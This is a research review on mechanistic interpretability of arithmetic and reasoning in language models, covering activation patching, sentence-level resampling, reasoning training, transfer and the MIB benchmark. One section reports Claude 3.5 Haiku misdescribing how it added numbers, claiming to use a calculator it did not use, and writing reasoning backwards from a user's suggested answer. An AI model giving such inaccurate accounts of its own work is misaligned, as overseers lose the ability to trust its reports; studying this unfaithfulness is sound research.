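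Merin therefore used patching on problems that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without writing any steps. Merin replaced the activations, in every layer, at all five tokens between the equation for B and the token just before the answer. If the model had worked out B and passed it on through these tokens, the answer should have changed to match. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin patched one of the numbers in the equation. The model seems to go back to the original numbers and combine them late, since they kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28. A second test did not settle whether the final answer is partly computed a little earlier.

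The same model does hold an unwritten intermediate result when it recalls facts. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", it has to identify the country before the capital. Replacing the activation at the city's name with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital 82% to 84% of the time, from as early as layer 4. The model may therefore handle two unwritten steps differently for sums and for facts, although Merin tested only single-digit sums and does not generalise from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, does seem to compute 9 as an intermediate result when solving (4 + 5) * 3.

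Merin tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, on the problem about Maya's stickers. A faint trace of the subtotal, 60, was readable just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, 47. But 60 is also 47 + 13, so the trace can't show whether the model added first or found the answer and then added the 13 back. This ambiguity goes away when the model writes the 60 down.

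### Claude's account of its own addition

A model's description of its reasoning may not match what it did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as in the bare sum. These features combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding as training adjusted its weights.

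This explanation is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it may seem, because Claude gave it after answering. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, later forward passes could have used that text, and Claude might actually have carried the 1.

In three other examples, the reasoning came before the answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and Claude computed the root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph shows only a guess. The method could have missed a real calculation, however. In the third example, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Claude's reasoning led to the new number, whereas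 a wrong suggestion never changed the square root. Claude can therefore write similar reasoning whether or not it did the calculation described. All these examples are mathematical, and the researchers could not explain why Claude relied on the user's suggestion.

### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that methods built for a single forward pass are too fine-grained for long reasoning, so they analyse it sentence by sentence. They gave DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten hard mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so each took thousands of forward passes.

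To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they had the model finish the solution 100 times from just after $S$ and 100 times from just before it, where it could write a different sentence $T$. They then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the model has written $S$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it has written $T$. The condition $T \not\approx S$ keeps only the runs in which the new sentence $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if both sets of runs give the same distribution of answers and grows as the two distributions become more different.

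One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switches to a plan of converting the number to decimal, and from then on it is much more likely to reach 19.

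Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt generally had the most influence by this measure. Sentences that calculate had less, because the calculation usually follows once the model has chosen a plan. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, the calculating sentences had the largest effect. So a calculation can have a low importance score and still be necessary, since a wrong sum would spoil the answer. Calculations make up a third of the sentences, but knowing how a model adds would explain little about why a solution takes one direction rather than another.

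Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, again mostly sentences containing plans, doubts or checks. The evidence that these heads matter more than others is modest. The model got 64% of a set of MATH problems right. Removing the top 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all its heads, lowered this to 28%, but removing the same number of other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it receives.

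The researchers repeated the resampling and the attention analysis on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and got similar results, but they used the same ten questions. Their third method blocks attention to one sentence and measures the effect on later ones. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) applied this method to QwQ-32B's solutions to problems from AIME, another mathematics competition, and found that it predicted the logical links between steps no better than linking each step to the nearest ones. The method may be too noisy, or the model's computation may not follow the logic of its text.

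Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily improve it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but that these are not the behaviours most associated with right answers.

The closest counterpart outside mathematics is Nguyen and colleagues' work on written deductions, but they patched attention heads instead of resampling sentences, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. Resampling should carry over easily from arithmetic to other tasks, such as planning how to open Anna's locked chest, because it only requires a final answer to compare.

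### What reasoning training adds

Developers use two main methods to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions, often from a stronger model. If either method leaves the base model's mechanisms in place, findings about addition in ordinary models should still apply to the reasoning models it produces.

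Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, and found a vector for each category that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

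For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-32B, for example, rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. Random vectors made the base model worse. For models trained by imitation, the method recovered only about 11%, though this average seems to include one model trained both ways.

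Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation installs new ones. The first conclusion has better support. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but it does not show that the base model could have organised them, because the reasoning model still determined when to intervene. The second conclusion is inferred from a failure to recover the difference, which poor vectors could also explain. The researchers tested the rebuilt models only on mathematics, and they say their categories are biased towards it, although they chose the categories using questions from many subjects.

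Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that a direction already present in Llama 3.1 8B makes the reasoning model derived from it backtrack, but has no such effect in Llama itself. This reasoning model learned by imitation, and Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost none of its advantage over Llama by steering Llama. Imitation may therefore connect existing representations to new behaviour that steering the base model could not reproduce.

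Neither study looked at the circuits for addition. Researchers could do so in the same pair of models by taking the 28 neurons that add in Llama 3.1 8B, removing them from the reasoning model, and checking whether it makes mistakes in its written sums.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Training a model only on mathematics and testing it on other subjects provides another kind of evidence. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics generally carried over to other subjects better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same mathematics problems. The imitation models copied solutions a larger model had written with its long reasoning either on or off.

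| Test | Base model | Imitation, short solutions | Imitation, long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7% | 32.3% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science | 42.6% | 48.7% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding | 29.7% | 23.5% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 69.3% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved coding and left instruction-following intact, while imitation harmed both. But such gains may be misleading. Imitating short solutions raised the mathematics average by less than five points and planning by almost 59, so better mathematics can't be the main reason planning improved. The base model may have failed many planning questions for a reason as simple as the form of its answers.

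This one test also distorts the researchers' overall measure:

$$\text{transferability index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

For other reasoning tasks, the index is 741.5 for the model that imitated short solutions and 79.6 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Without the planning test, the first figure would be negative.

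Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model. On instruction-following prompts, the next-token probabilities diverged from the base model's by 0.019 after reinforcement learning and by 0.283 after imitation of short solutions. When asked for a resignation email, an imitation model wrote words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a problem. Average activations also moved less after reinforcement learning, but on tasks that need little reasoning the shifts were similar, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation of long reasoning. The reinforcement-learning model nevertheless averaged 53.2% on those tasks, while the imitation model averaged only 21.1%. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the loss of performance, and none of these measurements identifies a component or what it computes.

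Later results on transfer are less encouraging. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a more even mix of skills than imitation does, but brings limited gains outside mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) cites two earlier projects, General Reasoner and GURU, as evidence that training on mathematics alone is not enough for general reasoning.

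*When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base on one of four domains at a time. The model's mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever domain it trained on, but its scores on logic and puzzles barely improved unless it trained on those. If the training had improved a mechanism that mathematics and logic share, we would expect training on mathematics to raise the logic score too. More likely, the base model was already capable of much of the mathematics, and almost any training of this kind helped it use that ability.

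Even a gain in both directions would not establish a shared mechanism. A model that learns from mathematics to write more steps, check them and state its answer clearly will do better on many tests, even if it uses entirely different components to deduce and to add. A lack of transfer does not show that the mechanisms are separate either, since training may leave a shared component unchanged if it already works well. A better test would be to find the components that training on mathematics altered, restore them to their earlier state and see whether the gains in mathematics and in, say, coding disappear together.

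## Arguments about which domain to study

Explaining one behaviour of one model can take a team months, so interpretability researchers have to choose which behaviours to study. Some argue that arithmetic and other simple problems are the right place to learn how to explain a network at all. Others think such problems make methods look better than they are.

### Peas, mice and retinas

Defenders of simple tasks often appeal to the history of biology. Gregor Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity by crossing peas, whose traits are easy to separate and count, and the rules turned out to hold far beyond peas. A small network with a known task gives researchers similar control, since they can retrain it many times and test it on every input. Defenders expect to learn what a good explanation looks like and then find out which principles still hold in larger models, without claiming that a large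 model works the same way.

This approach can work in small networks that add. *PLOT* (2026) describes a search for the carries in a recurrent network trained to add four-bit binary numbers. With the best version of the method, swapping a carry's activations between two sums changed the output as expected about 94% of the time. No search for a carry in a pretrained language model has been nearly as convincing.

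But the comparison with biology also gives reasons for caution. Mendel's rules extend to other species because those species inherit traits through much the same machinery, whereas two networks trained on different data may have no machinery in common. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people. According to *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), the retina is an even closer parallel. Scientists long studied it with simple bars and grids. When they switched to natural scenes, they discovered neurons that respond only to an object moving differently from its background, a function they could not have worked out from bars and grids alone. Researchers who study a language model only on sums may miss parts of it in the same way, since 36 + 59 doesn't require the model to keep track of who believes what.

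### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues also tested whether a simplified description of a network still matches it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second attention layer using common interpretability methods.

One simplification kept only the few directions along which the layer's queries and keys vary most. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

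Another simplification had the opposite fault. The network directs most of its attention to the latest unmatched opening bracket, so the researchers forced all the attention onto the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on unfamiliar patterns, but it did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new data but not on another.

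The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer networks that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest for predictions that depend on one exact piece of context, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable name, and smaller for spaces and keywords. When they simplified an attention head that seemed to copy earlier names, the simplified and original networks agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in another language.

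None of these tasks is arithmetic, and all the networks were small. But addition also requires using particular inputs exactly, so simplified accounts of it may be especially fragile. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, tested their nine-term helix on numbers up to 99. GPT-J can write 340 as a single token, so researchers could check whether the same helix explains how it adds 250 and 90.

### Do toy problems flatter the methods?

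Some AI safety researchers object to toy problems because people already know how to solve them. A person can recognise modular addition inside a network because they could write the program themselves in one line. Nobody could write a program for most of what language models do, so researchers would have to discover those procedures without knowing what to look for. These critics think that dissecting adding networks by hand does little to help explain large models, just as writing short programs by hand does little to create software that can write programs. They also think that toy research should by now have led to tools that compete with other engineering methods, and they see no clear trend in that direction.

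Defenders reply that many scientific theories began with toy problems, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. The critics accept that basic insights have value but doubt that they help safety more than other research would.

Research on addition gives both sides some support, because a toy problem produced useful hypotheses that did not always hold in language models. The small network that adds on a circle gave later researchers something specific to look for, and they found Fourier features in pretrained language models. But it suggested that a model would add months on a circle of twelve, which Llama 3.1 8B does not do.

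The critics are also right that the hardest part, explaining what a circuit does, still depends on people. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that researchers have increasingly automated the search for circuits but still largely rely on human analysis to explain them. Existing benchmarks also mostly test the search, so a method that scores well may find the right attention heads for a story task without helping anyone understand what those heads do.

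A further objection applies to hand-picked circuits in any domain. An untrained, random network can be made to perform a task just by deleting some of its weights, but it would be odd to say that the random network was already doing the task. A circuit search also removes parts of a network until what remains does the task, so a circuit that works in isolation is weak evidence about the intact model. Predicting how the intact model will respond to a change gives better evidence, as when Feucht and colleagues patched the total from a question about months into a plain sum.

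### Whether to study mechanisms at all

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to mechanistic interpretability in general, not only to work on toy problems. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may be only a paragraph long. They doubt that anyone can compress the weights into such an explanation without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

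Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting use. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which they say they have used to make models more honest and more resistant to attack.

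The compression argument is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. A single mechanism can have a much shorter description than the model that contains it. For example, one sentence is enough to state the finding that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition. But even for addition, a short description omits many details. Saying that a model combines the size of the answer with its last digit leaves out how thousands of neurons contribute and doesn't explain which sums the model gets wrong.

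Neel Nanda, first author of the study of modular addition, now takes a position between these two. In late 2025, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed what they called a pragmatic vision for interpretability, in which researchers choose tasks for their relevance to real problems.

An earlier DeepMind result shows the advantage of this. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the company gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, after disappointing results. The features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The practical task revealed this weakness because it allowed a comparison with a simpler method.

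Arithmetic seldom offers a useful task on which to compare interpretability with other methods, because people can work out 36 + 59 without looking inside a model. Predicting a model's mistakes is an exception, and it is a more demanding test than showing that a circuit can reproduce sums. The digit circuit that de Varda and colleagues found predicted mistakes no better than the model's own uncertainty did.

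Using a real model doesn't make a task realistic. When researchers study how GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism about letters, they lose most of the control that a toy network gives them, because they can't easily retrain the model or test every text it might receive. Yet they may learn no more about how models reason in ordinary use than they would from a toy. The advantage of a real model is that it has other abilities, which the narrow task may draw on. For example, researchers could discover that a model uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months only by studying a model that had learned ordinary addition.

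### Testing the same methods on four tasks

Many researchers regard arithmetic as a good place to test new tools. If they are right, the methods that do best on sums should also do best elsewhere. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, allows a direct check because it scores the same methods on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gifts | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
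| Arithmetic | What is the sum of 13 and 25? | 38 |
| Colours | A box is brown. What colour is a box? (four options) | The letter for brown |
| Science | School science questions with four options, in an easy and a harder set | A letter |

The benchmark's designers chose the first two tasks because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively, and the others because researchers had not. The designers wanted to find out whether methods that work on familiar tasks also work on new ones.

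One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. The method ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits of increasing size. It measures the faithfulness $f$ of each, then calculates

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the proportion of the model's connections in the circuit. CMD stands for circuit-model distance. A score near 0 means that even small circuits behave much like the whole model. On arithmetic, the benchmark scores only Llama 3.1 8B, because GPT-2 small can't do the sums and the other two models split numbers into digits. These are that model's scores:

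| Method | Gifts | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Harder science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, averaged over steps between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| The same, averaged over steps between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
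| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The three best methods outperform the others on arithmetic and on every other task. Part of their advantage comes from the scoring, which counts all of a component's outgoing connections when a method selects the whole component.

Arithmetic is much less useful for choosing among the three best methods, because they all score almost perfectly on it. The version that averages over activations ties for first on sums but is clearly the worst of the three on science questions.

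Testing only on arithmetic can also make a poor method look good. The information flow routes method links components whose outputs closely resemble the inputs of later ones, without intervening on the model. It does far better than a random ranking on arithmetic, but slightly worse than random on the harder science questions and the task about gifts.

New methods have shown the same pattern. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition based on the benchmark. One entry discarded connections that were helpful in some samples of the data and harmful in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.01 on arithmetic, where lower is better, which was as good as nearly any method. But it scored 0.45 on colour questions in the same model. Having only 110 training examples for those questions may have contributed, but the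 entry scored 0.08 or better on them in two smaller models, so the task alone doesn't explain the failure.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. The benchmark also measures the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher when the chosen components help the model reach the right answer. By this measure, attribution patching of whole components, with averaging, was the best method for colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 1.87. On arithmetic it scored only 0.39, while the best methods scored about 1. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best.

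The benchmark also includes a small network that its designers trained to solve the gift task with a known circuit, so they could check methods against that circuit instead of relying on faithfulness. Attribution patching scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect, but activation patching, which it estimates, scored only 0.28, worse than a random ranking. The designers suggest that they may have used too few examples, because activation patching is slow, or that testing connections one at a time may miss their combined effects. Without a known circuit, researchers might naturally have assumed that the direct measurement was more accurate than the estimate. This result strongly supports studying simple domains, but it comes from a network built around a known mechanism. When a pretrained model does sums, researchers know the correct answer but not the mechanism.

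### Looking for the carry

The other part of *MIB* shows why that difference matters. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, which for arithmetic is whether adding the units digits produces a carry.

The sum 17 + 25 has a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found where a model represents the carry, copying that representation from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark counts how often such swaps produce the expected answer. It applies the same test to the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions and to facts about cities from the RAVEL dataset.

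Distributed alignment search performed best overall among the original methods. It learns directions in the activations along which swaps have the predicted effect. The table gives its score at the best layer.

| What the method has to find | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 93% | 91% |
| Position of the right option, easy science questions | 88% | 84% |
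| A city's country | 67% | 64% |
| The carry | 35% | 65% |

Muratore and Mathis (2026) found in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that random directions score 26% on the carry in both models. They also note that the arithmetic scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper, and they use the scores they could reproduce from that paper's code. This report gives the same scores.

Low scores make it hard to tell methods apart, just as near-perfect ones do. In Gemma, features from sparse autoencoders seemed as good as the model's ordinary dimensions for finding the carry, at 44% and 43%. But for finding the position of the correct option in colour questions, the features scored 65% and the ordinary dimensions 84%, a clear difference that testing only the carry would have missed.

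Improvements on other variables have not carried over to arithmetic either. In the 2025 competition, a modified version of distributed alignment search raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 64% to 79%, but its score for the carry was still 65%. The method Muratore and Mathis introduced in November 2026 reached 46% on the carry in Gemma and 64% in Llama. When they trained it to make Gemma give an answer of their choice, it succeeded 94.8% of the time on colour questions and 63.7% on sums, where chance is 50%. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes another method that improves on unsupervised ones for colour questions and cities.

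*MIB* allows that the methods may be failing to find the carry, that the models may not compute one, or that they may store it in a form these methods can't detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 without carrying, and in Llama 3 8B the neurons for the units digit don't supply the carry. Even a better method might therefore score low, because there may be no carry to find. The original argument for studying arithmetic was that researchers know the right answer. They know that 17 + 25 is 42, but not whether the model carries a one to get there.

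### A carry that the model doesn't use

A high score can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found what looked like the missing carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Distributed alignment search normally only rotates the activations before choosing which directions to swap, but they also let it stretch and skew two of the directions, which made the swaps much more successful. For example, copying the absence of a carry into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

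However, the model does not seem to use this carry. Sutter and colleagues show how a search can create such a feature from two unrelated directions. In a simplified version, suppose that a coordinate $d$ is +1 when the units produce a carry and −1 when they don't. Another coordinate, $s$, raises or lowers the answer by 10 if someone pushes it far enough. The model never uses $d$ to set $s$, but the search can describe the same activations with new coordinates:

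$$u = d, \qquad w = s - kd$$

A swap replaces $u$ with its value from another sum and leaves $w$ alone. Converting back to the original coordinates gives

$$d' = d_{\text{other}}, \qquad s' = s + k\,(d_{\text{other}} - d)$$

The swap therefore also moves $s$, by an amount that depends on $k$. With $k = 4$, replacing a carry with no carry shifts $s$ by −8. If that shift is large enough, the answer falls by 10, which is the change expected from removing a real carry. But $d$ and $s$ are linked only in the coordinates that the search selected.

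Sutter and colleagues checked this by removing the two directions from the model. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as when they removed random directions. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. They also moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two directions. Ordinary sums lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same, between a region where it rose and one where it fell. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the perpendicular direction changed the answer.

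The same method could make a nonsensical rule look real. In Pythia-1B, it found a feature that made the verb plural when the subject was a woman and singular when the subject was a man. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

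The example is a good argument for testing tools on arithmetic, provided that the tests check more than whether a swap has the expected effect. Sutter and colleagues exposed the false carry with the help of an exact hypothesis and an easy measure of accuracy. The lesson extends to other domains because researchers also fit directions to control what a model says about somebody's beliefs. If the model answers belief questions just as well without those directions, it may not normally use them. Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering methods outside this framework can lead to the same mistake, which would include some of the work that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to the study of mechanisms.

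### What to look for in a domain

These arguments suggest that a task worth studying should let researchers show when an explanation is wrong, ideally with a control that breaks the suspected mechanism and little else. Researchers should also be able to test the explanation on cases unlike the ones that produced it, as the bracket experiments show. If the purpose is to compare methods, the task should be hard enough to reveal differences between them, but not so hard that they all fail. If the purpose is practical, knowing the mechanism should help researchers do something better than they could with a simpler method.

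No domain does well on every count:

| Domain | Exposing a wrong explanation | Testing it on new cases | Practical value so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Easy for the answer, harder for intermediate steps | Unlimited sums, formats and units | Predicting and correcting some errors |
| Deduction | Fairly easy with formal rules | Many rules and subjects, if the model can solve them | Studying bias towards plausible conclusions |
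| Rhyme planning | Hard, since researchers disagree about what counts as a plan | Many couplets, but few other kinds of plan | Little |
| Belief stories | Possible with matched tasks that involve no people | Short stories are easy to vary, realistic ones are not | Little |

Arithmetic is best for finding out whether a tool gives false results, because researchers can change the operands while keeping the result the same, remove a supposed carry, and count the mistakes. It is a poor choice for showing that a tool is useful, and the benchmark suggests that a ranking of methods based on sums alone can't be trusted for other tasks. Even for testing tools, it would help to pick a variable that the model is known to use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total in a month question is a better candidate than the carry, because patching it into a plain sum has already shown what it does.

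Deduction balances experimental control with practical relevance better than its smaller literature suggests. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows, and researchers can keep the form of an argument while changing its subject from dogs to letters. Models also tend to accept plausible but invalid arguments, a practical fault on which researchers can compare a repair based on a mechanism with a simpler one. Letting Qwen2.5-32B write out its reasoning already reduces this bias, so a repair based on a mechanism would need to do better than that. The main obstacle is that the models researchers usually dissect still fail many logic problems.

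Rhyme planning is worth studying because the model has to prepare for a word before writing it, which a one-token sum can't show. But a new tool would be hard to judge on couplets while researchers still disagree about whether most open models plan them. The sentences in which a model has to subtract before writing "is" or "are" might be a clearer choice, since each has only one right verb. These sentences require only a very short plan, so Sokoban is still better for studying how a network compares possible routes.

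Belief stories are harder to control than sums, but the comparison with outdated photographs shows that good controls exist. The next step would be to find a matched task for the earlier inference, from what someone saw to what that person believes. For instance, researchers might write a story and ask the model what a security camera recorded while its view was blocked. If the model used the same components for the camera and the person, the case for a mechanism specific to people would be weaker. Researchers could learn more from this comparison than from another story about Anna, even though a question about a camera has little practical importance of its own.
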